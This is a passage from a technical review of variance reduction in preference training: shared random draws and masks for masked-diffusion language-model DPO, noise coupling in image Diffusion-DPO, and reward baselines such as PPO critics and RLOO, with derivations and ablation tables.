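where $V_t$ is the variance due to the choice of timestep and $V_m$ the variance due to the choice of mask at a given timestep. Four masks at one timestep leave $V_t+V_m/4$. Four timesteps with one mask each leave $V_t/4+V_m/4$ for the same computation. One mask per timestep is therefore always at least as good.

The remaining technique is common random numbers (which the paper calls antithetic sampling). For each answer, the policy and the reference model use the same timesteps and masks, while the winner and the loser use separate draws. In the city example, suppose the reference model generates "New York" 40% of the time and the policy generates it 50% of the time, so the true difference in log-probability is 0.22. With a shared mask, the estimated difference is 0 when one word is hidden and 0.45 when both are. With separate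 masks, it ranges from −1.39 to 1.83, and its variance is about 26 times higher.

The gain depends on a positive correlation between the two models' estimates. Zhu and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.99998 after 20 training steps and 0.9992 in the finished model. But they computed it across 128 different examples, so it partly reflects that some texts are less likely than others under both models. The theorem requires a correlation across repeated draws for the same text. The measured score variances are better evidence of that correlation. Sharing cut the variance about a thousandfold, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.999 if the two models' estimates are equally noisy.

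### What the ablation found

To test the three devices, Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA 8B Instruct, a masked-diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on 350,000 preference pairs under different sampling schemes. In the table, "4×1" means four timesteps with one mask each. The GSM8K and Math benchmarks test mathematics, GPQA tests graduate-level science, HumanEval and MBPP test programming, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. A GPT-4 model judged the answers for the last three rows.

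| | Before DPO | 1×1 separate | 1×1 shared | 1×4 shared | 2×2 shared | 4×1 shared | 4×1 separate | 8×1 shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score variance | – | – | 44.0 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 2183.7 | 1.0 |
| Loss variance | – | – | 0.087 | 0.032 | 0.0073 | 0.0031 | 62.0 | 0.0026 |
| Gradient variance | – | – | 13.0 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 80.7 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
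| Math | 42.2 | 41.6 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 42.4 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| GPQA | 33.3 | 34.3 | 34.3 | 34.9 | 36.4 | 36.4 | 35.9 | 36.9 |
| HumanEval | 49.4 | 48.2 | 50.6 | 48.2 | 48.8 | 51.2 | 47.0 | 52.4 |
| MBPP | 41.0 | 41.4 | 40.6 | 40.8 | 41.0 | 42.8 | 41.2 | 42.8 |
| IFEval | 62.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 64.8 | 66.2 | 66.1 | 65.8 | 66.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 10.0 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 13.8 | 13.4 | 13.9 | 15.6 | 14.3 |
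| AlignBench | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| MT-Bench | 7.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.3 |

With four draws, giving up sharing raised the score variance about a thousandfold but hurt the benchmark results only modestly. GSM8K fell from 82.8 to 82.0 and HumanEval fell by 4.2 points, while Arena-Hard rose from 13.9 to 15.6, the best result of any scheme.

The run with a single shared draw had far lower score variance than the run with four separate draws, but it did worse on eight of the nine benchmarks, scoring 80.1 on GSM8K. Its gradient variance was slightly higher, at 13.0, and it used a quarter of the draws.

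Gradient variance doesn't explain the results either. One timestep with four shared masks takes the same computation as four separate draws and had less than half their gradient variance, but it too did worse on eight benchmarks. GSM8K scores follow the number of different timesteps more closely than any of the measured variances. They are 80.1 to 81.4 with one timestep, 82.3 with two, 82.0 to 82.8 with four and 83.3 with eight.

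The variance figures are rough. Zhu and colleagues computed them from eight repetitions on 128 pairs, and they recorded the gradient for only one layer in the first block of the network. In theory, quadrupling the number of independent draws should divide the score variance by four, but the measured value fell by a factor of twenty, from 44.0 to 2.2. A few extreme draws can dominate an estimate from so few repetitions. The gradient figures fit the theory better, falling from 13.0 with one draw to 2.5 with four and 1.6 with eight.

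The benchmark differences are hard to interpret without repeated runs, and Zhu and colleagues repeated only the full method, with three random seeds. It averaged 82.9 on GSM8K (standard deviation 0.6) and 52.0 on HumanEval (0.7). If the other schemes vary as much between runs, the loss of 0.8 on GSM8K could easily be chance, but the loss of 4.2 on HumanEval probably isn't. The full method averaged 35.7 on GPQA and 65.1 on IFEval, both more than a point below the headline run in the last column. The researchers left benchmarks that rely on a judge, including Arena-Hard, out of the repeated runs.

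The headline comparison also gives the two methods unequal computation, since the "naive DPO" baseline uses one draw per ELBO and the full method uses eight. In an extra test of the same two methods on an open dataset of 10,000 mathematical preference pairs, naive DPO lowered the GSM8K score from 78.6 to 77.1, while masked-diffusion VRPO raised it to 78.8. Neither comparison separates the effect of variance reduction that needs no extra computation from the effect of eight times as many draws.

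### Why so much score noise did so little harm

Zhu and colleagues explain the mismatch by distinguishing optimisation from generalisation. Their method makes the training steps more accurate, but benchmark scores also depend on how well the learned behaviour carries over to new tasks. They suggest that separate draws may expose the model to more varied data patterns, which could help on some benchmarks. In an earlier version of the paper, they also listed the limited benefits on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard as a limitation.

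A weakness of the suggestion about variety is that, with separate draws, the additional masked texts go to the reference model, which is frozen. The policy trains on the same number of masked texts in both cases, so the additional variety can affect it only through the weight. The single-draw runs also count against the suggestion on Arena-Hard, where sharing raised the score from 11.9 to 13.5. Variation between runs is a simpler explanation for the high score of 15.6.

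Another reason the noise did little damage is the shape of the DPO weight. A wildly wrong score gives a weight near 0 or near 1. If the correct weight is one half, as it is for every pair at the start of training, then on a given step about half the pairs count double and the rest don't count at all, but the average weight is still right. The bias appears only when true scores move away from zero, and in this one-epoch run they probably stayed small. The losses with shared draws were mostly above 0.4, which corresponds to a score of about 0.7 and a correct weight of one third. The bias could matter more if training pushed the policy further from the reference model.

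### Complementary masks

The gradient measurements also suggest that most of the remaining noise comes from the choice of mask rather than the choice of timestep. The gradient variance was 13.0 with one timestep and one mask, and 4.7 with one timestep and four masks. Fitting the formula $V_t+V_m/n_m$ to these numbers gives about 11 for the mask variance $V_m$ and 2 for the timestep variance $V_t$, though the fit is crude.

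Complementary masks, which are antithetic sampling in the proper sense, reduce this part of the noise. Suppose an answer has an easy token with a log-probability of 0 and a hard one with a log-probability of −2, and the code hides one of them at random. Multiplying by 2 to make up for the visible token gives an estimate of 0 or −4. If the code also hides the other token in a second copy of the answer, the two estimates always average to −2.

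Coupled-GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method behind the code-writing model DiffuCoder, uses such pairs of a mask and its complement. They are especially useful there because the method needs a separate estimate for each token, a visible token contributes nothing, and each pair hides every token exactly once. Ma and colleagues list scores of 73.2 on HumanEval and 78.6 on MBPP for DiffuCoder. These scores don't show how much the masks contributed, because they describe the whole model, which started from a different base than LLaDA.

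Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Stability to Diffusion*, developed a related method called MIRROR for ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. For each token they draw a uniform number $U$ and hide the token in one copy if $U<t$ and in the other if $U>1-t$. Both copies have the same masking rate, and the masks don't overlap when $t$ is below one half. If each loss has variance $v$ and the two have correlation $\rho$, their average has variance

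$$\frac{v}{2}(1+\rho).$$

Jia and colleagues emphasise that MIRROR reduces the mask noise by at least half when the correlation is negative. MIRROR takes twice the computation of a single mask, though, and two independent masks would also halve the noise for that computation. Compared with two independent masks, MIRROR multiplies the noise by $1+\rho$, so a correlation of −0.4 would remove 40% of the remaining noise.

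### Fixed and unevenly chosen timesteps

Using fixed timesteps removes the noise that comes from choosing them at random. GDPO, another reinforcement-learning method, does this with quadrature, which approximates a function's average over a continuous range from its values at a few fixed points. In the city example, evaluating "one word hidden" and "both words hidden" once each gives −0.69 every time. A long text has too many masking rates to evaluate them all, so quadrature leaves a small systematic error. The masks at each fixed timestep are still random, which is why Ma and colleagues describe the method as semi-deterministic.

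GDPO's best reported results are 82.3 on GSM8K and 67.2 on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. An earlier method, d1, which uses a cruder approximation of the likelihood, scores 82.1 and 42.2. The numbers come from separate papers with different settings, and the methods differ in more than their timesteps, so the 25-point difference on Countdown is only weak evidence for quadrature.

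Instead of fixing the timesteps, P-POTS, the other core method of Jia and colleagues, draws some of them more often than others. If the code draws $t$ from a distribution $p(t)$ and divides the loss by $p(t)$, the average stays the same for any $p$ that covers the whole range. Let $g(t)$ be the mean loss at timestep $t$ and $v(t)$ its variance. The variance of the reweighted loss is

$$\int_0^1\frac{g(t)^2+v(t)}{p(t)}\,dt-\Big(\int_0^1 g(t)\,dt\Big)^2,$$

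and it is smallest when $p(t)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{g(t)^2+v(t)}$. As a simple case, suppose this square root is 1 on half the timesteps and 3 on the other half. Uniform sampling makes the first integral 5. Drawing the difficult half three times as often makes it 4.

Jia and colleagues estimate $g$ and $v$ once before training, using 15 examples at each of 70 masking rates with 15 masks apiece, and fit a smooth curve to the results. On GSM8K, accuracy across repeated runs was 50.6–53.7% with standard training and 58.6–62.0% with P-POTS and MIRROR. On HiTab, a test of questions about tables, it rose from 52.9–62.6% to 66.0–68.6%. The spread between runs narrowed only on HiTab. These results are for fine-tuning without preferences, with both methods combined at twice the computation of standard training.

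P-POTS also minimises the variance of the loss, and a different distribution of masking rates may be best for the gradient. P-POTS usually draws high masking rates more often, but when Zhu and colleagues fixed the timestep in their DPO experiments, the gradient variance was highest at a low masking rate. It was 16.4 at $t=0.2$ and 7.8 at $t=0.8$, while the score variance rose from 0.65 to 1.26. They conclude that the timestep matters little compared with their method's very large effect on the score. The timestep matters relatively more for the gradient, because its twofold effect there is closer in size to the fourfold effect of sharing draws.

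### Unpaired preferences

*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* drops the pairs and trains on single answers with a "good" or "bad" label. It adapts Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a preference method inspired by a psychological theory of gains and losses. For each answer, the resulting method, ELBO-KTO, estimates the gain over the reference model, $\hat r=\hat B_\theta(y)-\hat B_{\text{ref}}(y)$, and minimises

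$$\lambda\big(1-\sigma(\pm\beta(\hat r-\hat b))\big),$$

with a plus sign for good answers and a minus sign for bad ones. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much each kind of label counts. An example needs two ELBOs instead of four, which halves the computation per example. The method spreads its draws over timesteps and shares them between the policy and the reference model, as masked-diffusion VRPO does.

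In the original KTO, $\hat b$ is an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model. ELBO-KTO instead uses the average of $\hat r$ over the batch, which requires no extra computation. The paper calls this a control variate, but a control variate would leave the average gradient unchanged, and this baseline changes it because it is inside a sigmoid. The paper also proves that the batch average gives the lowest variance of any constant baseline, but with independent draws for each answer, it removes only a fraction $1/m$ of the sampling variance in a batch of $m$ answers, or about 3% in a batch of 32. Its more important effect is probably to keep the scores near the steep middle of the sigmoid, where the gradient does not vanish.

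An automatic judge compared ELBO-KTO's answers with those of the original LLaDA model. ELBO-KTO's adjusted win rate was 65.9% after training on one dataset and 62.3% after training on another. Because the baseline is the model before this training, the results support the method as a whole but don't measure how much its variance reduction contributed.

### Noise inside an exponential

Reinforcement learning often makes several updates with the same rollouts. The policy changes between updates, so the code multiplies each rollout's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. For a masked-diffusion model, this ratio is $e^{\hat B_\theta-\hat B_{\text{old}}}$. The exponential is nonlinear, like the log-sigmoid, although Zhu and colleagues expect the log-sigmoid's absence to simplify their analysis here. Zero-mean Gaussian noise with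 a standard deviation of 2 in the exponent multiplies the average ratio by $e^2\approx7.4$.

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* introduces ESPO, which divides the exponent by the length of the text. If the ELBO of a 256-token answer rises by 0.05 per token, the raw ratio is about 360,000, and the adjusted one is 1.05. The same noise with a standard deviation of 2 now has almost no effect on the average. The adjusted ratio is more stable, but the correction is no longer exact because it doesn't use the true probability ratio.

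ESPO treats the whole answer as one action. On Sudoku, a version with a separate ELBO ratio for each token learned at first and then collapsed, while ESPO kept improving. Averaged over three answer lengths, ESPO raised LLaDA's score from 15.7% to 86.0% on Sudoku and from 18.7% to 81.0% on Countdown. ESPO also uses shared draws and complementary masks, but these results don't isolate the effect of either.

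A separate, more informative test varied the number of draws per ELBO. Using two or four draws instead of one clearly sped up learning on Sudoku but made little difference on Countdown, where rewards are sparse. Extra draws also add proportionally less training time than they do in DPO, because generating one answer takes 256 passes through the model in these experiments, regardless of the number of draws. Going from one draw to four increased training time by 61%, compared with a roughly fourfold increase for masked-diffusion VRPO.

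Training can sometimes avoid the random masks altogether. *DiRL* (Zhu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that writes blocks of text from left to right and applies masked diffusion only within each block. The training code follows the order in which the model filled in the tokens and computes the probability of each step exactly. This works for the model's own rollouts, where the order is known. The answers in a DPO dataset have no record of this order, especially when people or other models wrote them, so DPO still needs the ELBO.

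## DPO for image diffusion models: shared noise between winner and loser

The likelihoods that DPO needs are infeasible to compute for image diffusion models, as they are for masked-diffusion language models, so training code estimates them using random noise. The standard image loss averages over this noise outside the log-sigmoid, so using the same noise for winner and loser changes the loss itself as well as its variance.

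### From denoising errors to the Diffusion-DPO loss

An image diffusion model learns by removing noise. The training code mixes a clean image $x$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t=\alpha_t x+\sigma_t\epsilon$, and the network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$. The timestep $t$ runs from 0 (clean) to $T$ (almost pure noise). Up to a constant, the ELBO is minus a weighted average of the squared prediction errors, so a model that denoises an image better gives it a higher likelihood bound. The policy's improvement over the reference model on one noisy image is

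$$m_t(x,\epsilon)=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\|^2 .$$

Wallace and colleagues built a DPO loss from these improvements in 2023 and called it Diffusion-DPO. Their derivation starts from the whole path of ever less noisy images that leads to a finished picture. Lai and colleagues explain why nobody can use that version directly: it requires sampling only those paths that end in the given picture. Diffusion-DPO substitutes noised copies of the finished picture, a step that *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) spells out. The preference score then becomes

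$$s=\beta T\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big[\omega_t\,(m_t(x_w,\epsilon)-m_t(x_l,\epsilon))\big],$$

where $\omega_t$ is a weight for each timestep, which many implementations treat as constant.

The DPO loss at this score is $-\log\sigma(s)$, with the average inside the log-sigmoid. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. Since $-\log\sigma$ is convex,

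$$-\log\sigma(s)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon_w,\epsilon_l}\big[-\log\sigma(\hat s)\big],\qquad \hat s=\beta T\omega_t\,\big(m_t(x_w,\epsilon_w)-m_t(x_l,\epsilon_l)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the Diffusion-DPO loss. This step moves the average over timesteps and noise outside, but the average over the slightly less noisy image at the next step stays inside. That inner average has a closed form because the distributions are Gaussian, so the squared errors already contain a Rao–Blackwellisation.

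A single random timestep and noise sample give an unbiased estimate of this loss and its gradient. More draws reduce the variance but don't bring the loss closer to $-\log\sigma(s)$. Masked-diffusion VRPO averages its draws inside the log-sigmoid, so more draws do bring its loss closer to $-\log\sigma(s)$.

### Two kinds of sharing

The policy and the reference model always receive the same noisy image, because $m_t$ is derived from the ratio of the two models' probabilities along one path. The derivation therefore already includes common random numbers for the two models.

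The derivation of the loss adds up the path one timestep at a time, which naturally gives both images the same $t$, but it does not require the winner's noise $\epsilon_w$ to equal the loser's noise $\epsilon_l$. Published versions of the loss differ on this point. *SDPO* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) and *Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) give each image its own noise. The training algorithm in *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a different method from SDPO, draws one noise for both. *Di3PO* (Reddy, Malhi and colleagues, 2026) states that standard implementations share the timestep and the noise to reduce variance. VeRL-Omni's training library documentation, *Diffusion-DPO* (2026), also specifies one noise tensor and one timestep per pair.

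Sharing between winner and loser can do something that sharing with the reference model cannot. The gradient for one draw is proportional to

$$-\sigma(-\hat s)\,\big(\nabla_\theta m_t(x_w,\epsilon_w)-\nabla_\theta m_t(x_l,\epsilon_l)\big).$$

Both terms in the bracket come from the policy, so shared noise can cancel in the gradient's direction as well as in its weight.

### A different coupling gives a different loss

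Because the log-sigmoid is nonlinear, the expected loss depends on the coupling of $\epsilon_w$ and $\epsilon_l$.

Suppose the noise is either A or B, with equal probability, and the improvements are scaled so that the score is the winner's improvement minus the loser's. Policy P improves the winner by 3 under A and 1 under B, and the loser by 1 under A and −1 under B, so its average score is 2. Policy Q improves the winner by 1.6 and the loser by 0 under both, so its score is always 1.6.

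| Noise for winner and loser | Possible scores for P | Expected loss of P | Expected loss of Q | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 2 | 0.13 | 0.18 | P |
| Independent | 0, 2, 2, 4 | 0.24 | 0.18 | Q |

The two sampling schemes rank different policies first, and taking more draws would not change that. Shared noise gives the same ranking here as the DPO loss at the exact scores.

A second-order approximation shows where the difference comes from:

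$$\mathbb{E}[-\log\sigma(\hat s)]\approx-\log\sigma(s)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(s)\,\sigma(-s)\operatorname{Var}(\hat s).$$

The Diffusion-DPO loss thus contains a penalty on the variance of the score. With independent noise, this penalises a policy whose improvement on either image varies from draw to draw, while shared noise penalises only variation in the difference between the two improvements. Sharing noise brings the loss closer to the original DPO loss when the improvements are positively correlated and moves it further away when they are negatively correlated. For example, if policy P's improvements on the loser were swapped between A and B, shared noise would give scores of 4 or 0 and an expected loss of 0.36.

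At the start of training, when every weight is one half, shared and independent noise give the same expected gradient, and sharing affects only the variance. The two objectives diverge as the policy changes, and a large $\beta$ makes this happen quickly. In VeRL-Omni, the default $\beta$ is 2,000 and the loss multiplies the difference in improvement by $\beta/2$, so a difference of 0.002 gives a score of 2.

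The practical loss at the end of Lai and colleagues' derivation drops the log-sigmoid and keeps only the weighted difference of errors. For that loss, sharing noise reduces the gradient's variance without changing its expected value. However, without the log-sigmoid's weighting, training could raise the loser's error indefinitely.

Even with the log-sigmoid, the gap between the images can grow while the model gets worse at denoising the winner. Fu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO and found that the denoising errors of both images tended to rise, the loser's faster. To first order, the winner's error rises when the inner product of the two gradients is too large, the same condition that Yuan and colleagues found for text. Shared noise can increase this inner product on a single draw. But with equal weights, it doesn't change the average effect of an update on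 the winner, so sharing alone neither causes nor prevents the rise in the winner's error.

### When shared noise cancels little

Shared noise cancels only if it affects the two denoising errors in the same way. Near the pure-noise end, any two images for the same prompt give the network almost the same input, so most of the noise cancels. Most of the signal cancels too, because the noisy winner and loser are nearly indistinguishable. Near the clean end, image content dominates the input. A close-up portrait and a wide landscape then pose different denoising problems even with identical noise, so the covariance between their errors may be small.

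No published ablation appears to compare shared with independent winner–loser noise in Diffusion-DPO. The closest experiment is in *Improving Compositional Generation with Diffusion Models Using Lift Scores* (Yu and Gao, 2025). Their method accepts an image as matching a condition if including the condition lowers the denoising error. On two-dimensional synthetic data, they tried independent noise for the errors with and without the condition, shared noise with a fresh draw for each trial, and one shared draw for all trials.

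As expected with common random numbers, accuracy depended little on the number of trials when each trial used a fresh shared draw, while independent noise needed more trials to do well. With shared noise, accuracy fell slightly as the number of trials grew. The expected difference in error is the same with shared and independent noise, so fresh shared draws cannot introduce the bias that Yu and Gao suspect caused this drop. A better explanation may be that the exact criterion rejects too many good images, which would become clearer as the noise averages out. The test compares two predictions for one image, so it resembles sharing noise between the policy and reference model more than sharing it between two different images.

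### Timestep weighting in SDPO

The timestep is another source of noise in Diffusion-DPO. Sampling timesteps with reweighting, as in P-POTS, would keep the same objective because the average over timesteps is outside the log-sigmoid. SDPO uses importance weights differently.

Yang and colleagues worked with video diffusion models. They tracked the probabilities that the policy gave to denoising steps for preferred and rejected videos. For $t$ between 0 and 100, the probabilities fluctuated and often fell for both. Between 900 and 1,000, they rose together with little separation. Between 500 and 600, they were stable and clearly separated. (The paper also describes the unstable steps as nearly pure noise, but in its notation $t$ near 0 is the nearly clean end.)

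DPO-C&M and SDPO both use the ratio of the policy's probability for a denoising step to that step's probability under the noising process, given the finished video. DPO-C&M, the simpler method, clips this ratio to a narrow range around 1 and multiplies the loss by it. SDPO clips the inverse ratio, takes the larger of the winner's and loser's values, and puts it inside the log-sigmoid, where it rescales $\beta$. A low ratio therefore reduces a draw's influence in DPO-C&M but increases the multiplier in SDPO, which makes it hard to attribute the success of both methods to suppressing the same noisy timesteps.

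Each method trained CogVideoX-2B on 10,000 pairs of the model's own videos, ranked by people. The table gives total scores on VBench, a video-quality benchmark on which the model scored 80.91 before this training.

| Method | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 81.16 | 67.28 |
| DPO-C&M | 81.37 | 81.46 |
| SDPO | 81.53 | 81.68 |

The gains at 500 steps are small, but Diffusion-DPO's later collapse is large. The comparison used $\beta=2$ for Diffusion-DPO and 0.02 for the other two methods. For the same denoising errors, a $\beta$ 100 times smaller reduces the variance of the score by a factor of 10,000, which could by itself prevent extreme weights. But the smaller $\beta$ can't be the whole explanation, because Diffusion-DPO performed worse than the untrained model when Yang and colleagues used a very small $\beta$.

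Their most direct test of the timesteps trained Diffusion-DPO only on $t$ from 400 to 700. Scores were higher and more stable than with the full range, but training took longer and the model still collapsed eventually. The same restriction made almost no difference to SDPO. The result supports the claim that some timesteps do harm, but it doesn't isolate the effect of variance, because leaving out timesteps also changes the objective, as does clipping the weights.

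### Inversion instead of random noise

Diffusion-DPO adds random noise to a finished image, although the model would generate that image from particular noise. *InPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the random noise with an estimate of that particular noise. It runs DDIM, a sampler that turns noise into an image without adding randomness, backwards from the finished image. This produces a noisy version that the model should be able to turn back into roughly the same image in one step. The loss then compares the policy and the reference model on this noisy version.

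For a given timestep, image and policy, nothing random remains. The method removes all variance due to the choice of $\epsilon$ by replacing an average over all possible noises with the value at one selected noise, which changes the objective.

The ablations used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Pick-a-Pic v2, a dataset of human choices between images. The table shows median scores from PickScore and HPS, two automatic models of human preference.

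| Training | PickScore | HPS | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.72 | 26.65 | – |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.27 | 27.43 | 204.8 |
| InPO from the base model, 10 inversion steps | 21.76 | 28.24 | 57.6 |
| InPO after supervised training, 3 inversion steps | 21.83 | 28.51 | 36 |
| InPO after supervised training, 10 inversion steps | 21.89 | 28.52 | 57.6 |
| InPO after supervised training, 30 inversion steps | 21.96 | 28.57 | 136 |

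The full method first trains the model on the winning images, which gives it an advantage over Diffusion-DPO. The run from the base model skips this training and still does better than Diffusion-DPO on both scores, with less than a third of the GPU time. It scored slightly lower on a third measure, aesthetic quality (5.65 against 5.69).

Making the inversion more accurate by going from 3 steps to 30 added only 0.12 to PickScore and nearly quadrupled the GPU time, so a rough estimate of the noise may be enough. But these results don't show whether the benefit of inversion comes from realistic noise or from the absence of random draws. Fixing one random noise sample per image would separate the two, because it would remove the same randomness without fitting the noise to the image.

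On the larger SDXL model, InPO won 65.8% of comparisons against Diffusion-DPO according to HPS, a preference score, but only 46.9% according to CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

### Storing the noise that generated each image

If the model generated the training images itself, nobody has to estimate their noise afterwards. The same group stores it in Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, which introduces a method called PNAPO. It is designed for rectified-flow models, which learn nearly straight paths from noise to image. With a stored starting noise $x_T$ and a finished image $x_0$, the code can estimate any intermediate point as

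$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_T,\qquad 0\le t\le1 .$$

Only the timestep remains random. The winner and loser each keep their own noise, so the method loses the cancellation that shared noise provides, but it avoids drawing new noise during training.

The paper describes its loss as having lower variance, but its main theoretical argument is that stored noise should be more accurate, matching the model's real paths more closely than independent noise does. PNAPO therefore deliberately changes the objective, bringing it closer to the path-based loss from which Diffusion-DPO started.

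PNAPO also varies $\beta$ with the reward gap between the two images and with training progress. An ablation on the image model FLUX tests this change separately from the stored noise. The table lists median HPS scores; the untrained model scores 30.50.

| | Random noise | Stored noise |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed $\beta$ | 30.84 | 31.08 |
| Varying $\beta$ | 30.96 | 31.71 |

Stored noise added 0.24 with a fixed $\beta$ and 0.75 with a varying one. It raised PickScore by 0.09 and 0.19, respectively. This ablation is cleaner than the one for InPO because it changes the noise separately from the other main component. The HPS figures are probably too high for all the trained models, since the same HPS model chose the winners in the training data. In a user study with ten participants, PNAPO received 56% in overall preference and 52% in text alignment, much less than its 84.6% HPS win rate against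 Diffusion-DPO on one set of prompts.

The full PNAPO method used 35.2 GPU hours on FLUX, compared with 422.4 for Diffusion-DPO. PNAPO also changes $\beta$ and the path, so this twelvefold reduction can't be attributed to lower variance alone. The method limits the choice of data, because most existing preference datasets contain only finished images, and another model's starting noise would not identify a path for the policy. Lu and colleagues instead used the model to be trained to generate two images for each of 20,000 prompts.

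### Image pairs that differ only in the target region

Di3PO keeps the Diffusion-DPO loss and couples the winning and losing images. To improve spelling in generated images, Reddy and colleagues had Imagen 3 draw pictures with two panels on the same background, one with a correctly spelled word and the other with a misspelling. They cut each picture in half to get a winner and a loser, and a language model checked that the backgrounds matched. The training set had only 300 pairs.

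When both panels get the same added noise, the network receives nearly the same background input from each, so the background's contributions to the gradient nearly cancel. Suppose the background covers 90% of each panel, gradient noise is spread evenly over the area, and gradient noise from different regions is uncorrelated. If each panel's gradient has a variance of 1, their difference has a variance of 2 with independent added noise. With shared noise, only the lettering contributes, and the variance drops to 0.2 if the gradient noise from the two words is uncorrelated. Shared noise would help much less if the backgrounds were unrelated.

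The table shows how often words in the images were wrong, as measured by text-recognition software on 2,000 test prompts. The figures are averages over four random seeds.

| SDXL model | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.722 |
| Supervised training on the winners | 0.721 |
| DPO, pairs with different backgrounds | 0.745 |
| Di3PO | 0.646 |

The supervised result suggests that examples from a stronger image model were not enough by themselves. The comparison with ordinary DPO is more informative because it varies how closely the backgrounds match. But matched backgrounds both reduce noise and remove any systematic background difference that the policy could learn instead of the reason an image won. The second effect changes the average gradient and would remain even with unlimited noise draws. Training on the same 300 pairs with separate noise for each panel would keep the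 matched content but remove most of the noise cancellation.

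## Baselines in RLHF as control variates

Almost every RLHF system reduces rollout noise by subtracting a baseline $b$ from each rollout's reward. Training then makes a rollout more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

The subtraction doesn't change the average gradient. For a single prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]=\nabla_\theta J-b\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]=\nabla_\theta J,$$

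because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own outputs. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the same argument to each token separately, so the baseline may also depend on the text written so far. It must not depend on what the policy samples next. If the code used each rollout's own reward as its baseline, $R-b$ would always be zero, which removes all the noise but also all the signal.

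### Two responses with rewards 10 and 11

Suppose the policy has two equally likely responses to a prompt, A with a reward of 10 and B with a reward of 11. Its only parameter is the logit of B, and the derivative of the log-probability with respect to it is 0.5 for B and −0.5 for A.

| Sampled response | Gradient without a baseline | Gradient with a baseline of 10.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A (reward 10) | −5 | 0.25 |
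| B (reward 11) | 5.5 | 0.25 |

Both columns average 0.25, the exact gradient. But without a baseline, every step reinforces the sampled response, even when it is the worse one. Reducing the standard error to 0.25, the size of the gradient, would then take 441 rollouts, while a single rollout with the baseline gives the exact gradient.

The baseline doesn't have to be perfect. In this example the variance is $(10.5-b)^2/4$, so a baseline of 10 reduces it from 27.6 to 0.06.

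### PPO's value model

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm in early RLHF, trains a second network, called a value model or critic, to predict the final reward from the prompt and the text so far. This prediction serves as a baseline that changes from token to token. If the first half of an answer is excellent, the prediction is already high when the second half begins, so the second half gets credit only for what it adds.

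A baseline that depends on the current state of the conversation is most useful in long interactions. *SocialRL* (2026) derives the extra variance that accumulates over multiple turns when the baseline ignores that state. Suppose the expected reward is 0.5 at the start and has risen to 0.9 by the fifth turn because the conversation is going well. A baseline fixed at 0.5 then leaves an average surplus of 0.4 that does not come from the model's next reply.

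The critic adds to PPO's memory requirements, though. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Back to Basics* that PPO may need to hold four models in memory, the critic as well as the policy, the reference model and the reward model. When the critic serves only as a baseline, even a bad one leaves the average gradient unchanged. But PPO can also use the critic's predictions in place of the rewards that actually followed, which lowers the variance further and lets the critic's errors bias the gradient. A setting called $\lambda$ controls this. At $\lambda=1$ PPO uses only actual rewards, and at lower values it relies more on predictions.

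Ahmadian and colleagues tried λ values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 in generalized advantage estimation, where lower values reduce variance but add bias. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model trained on human comparisons. The policy earned more reward at higher values of λ. They argue that a pre-trained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens, so its gradients are not noisy enough to justify the bias. This is evidence against accepting bias to reduce variance, but not against unbiased baselines, which also helped in their experiments.

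### Leave-one-out and the group mean

If the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, their rewards can replace the critic. Ahmadian and colleagues brought an estimator of this kind from 2019 into RLHF under the name REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), where REINFORCE is the plain policy gradient. With $G$ rollouts, the baseline for rollout $i$ is the average reward of the others:

$$\hat g=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

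The other rollouts are independent of rollout $i$, so the estimate is unbiased. In the example with rewards 10 and 11, two rollouts are the same half the time, and the estimate is then 0. Otherwise it is 0.5, so the average is still 0.25.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won, as judged by GPT-4. Each method was compared with reference summaries in the first column and human-preferred replies in the other two.

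| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four rollouts | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two rollouts | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
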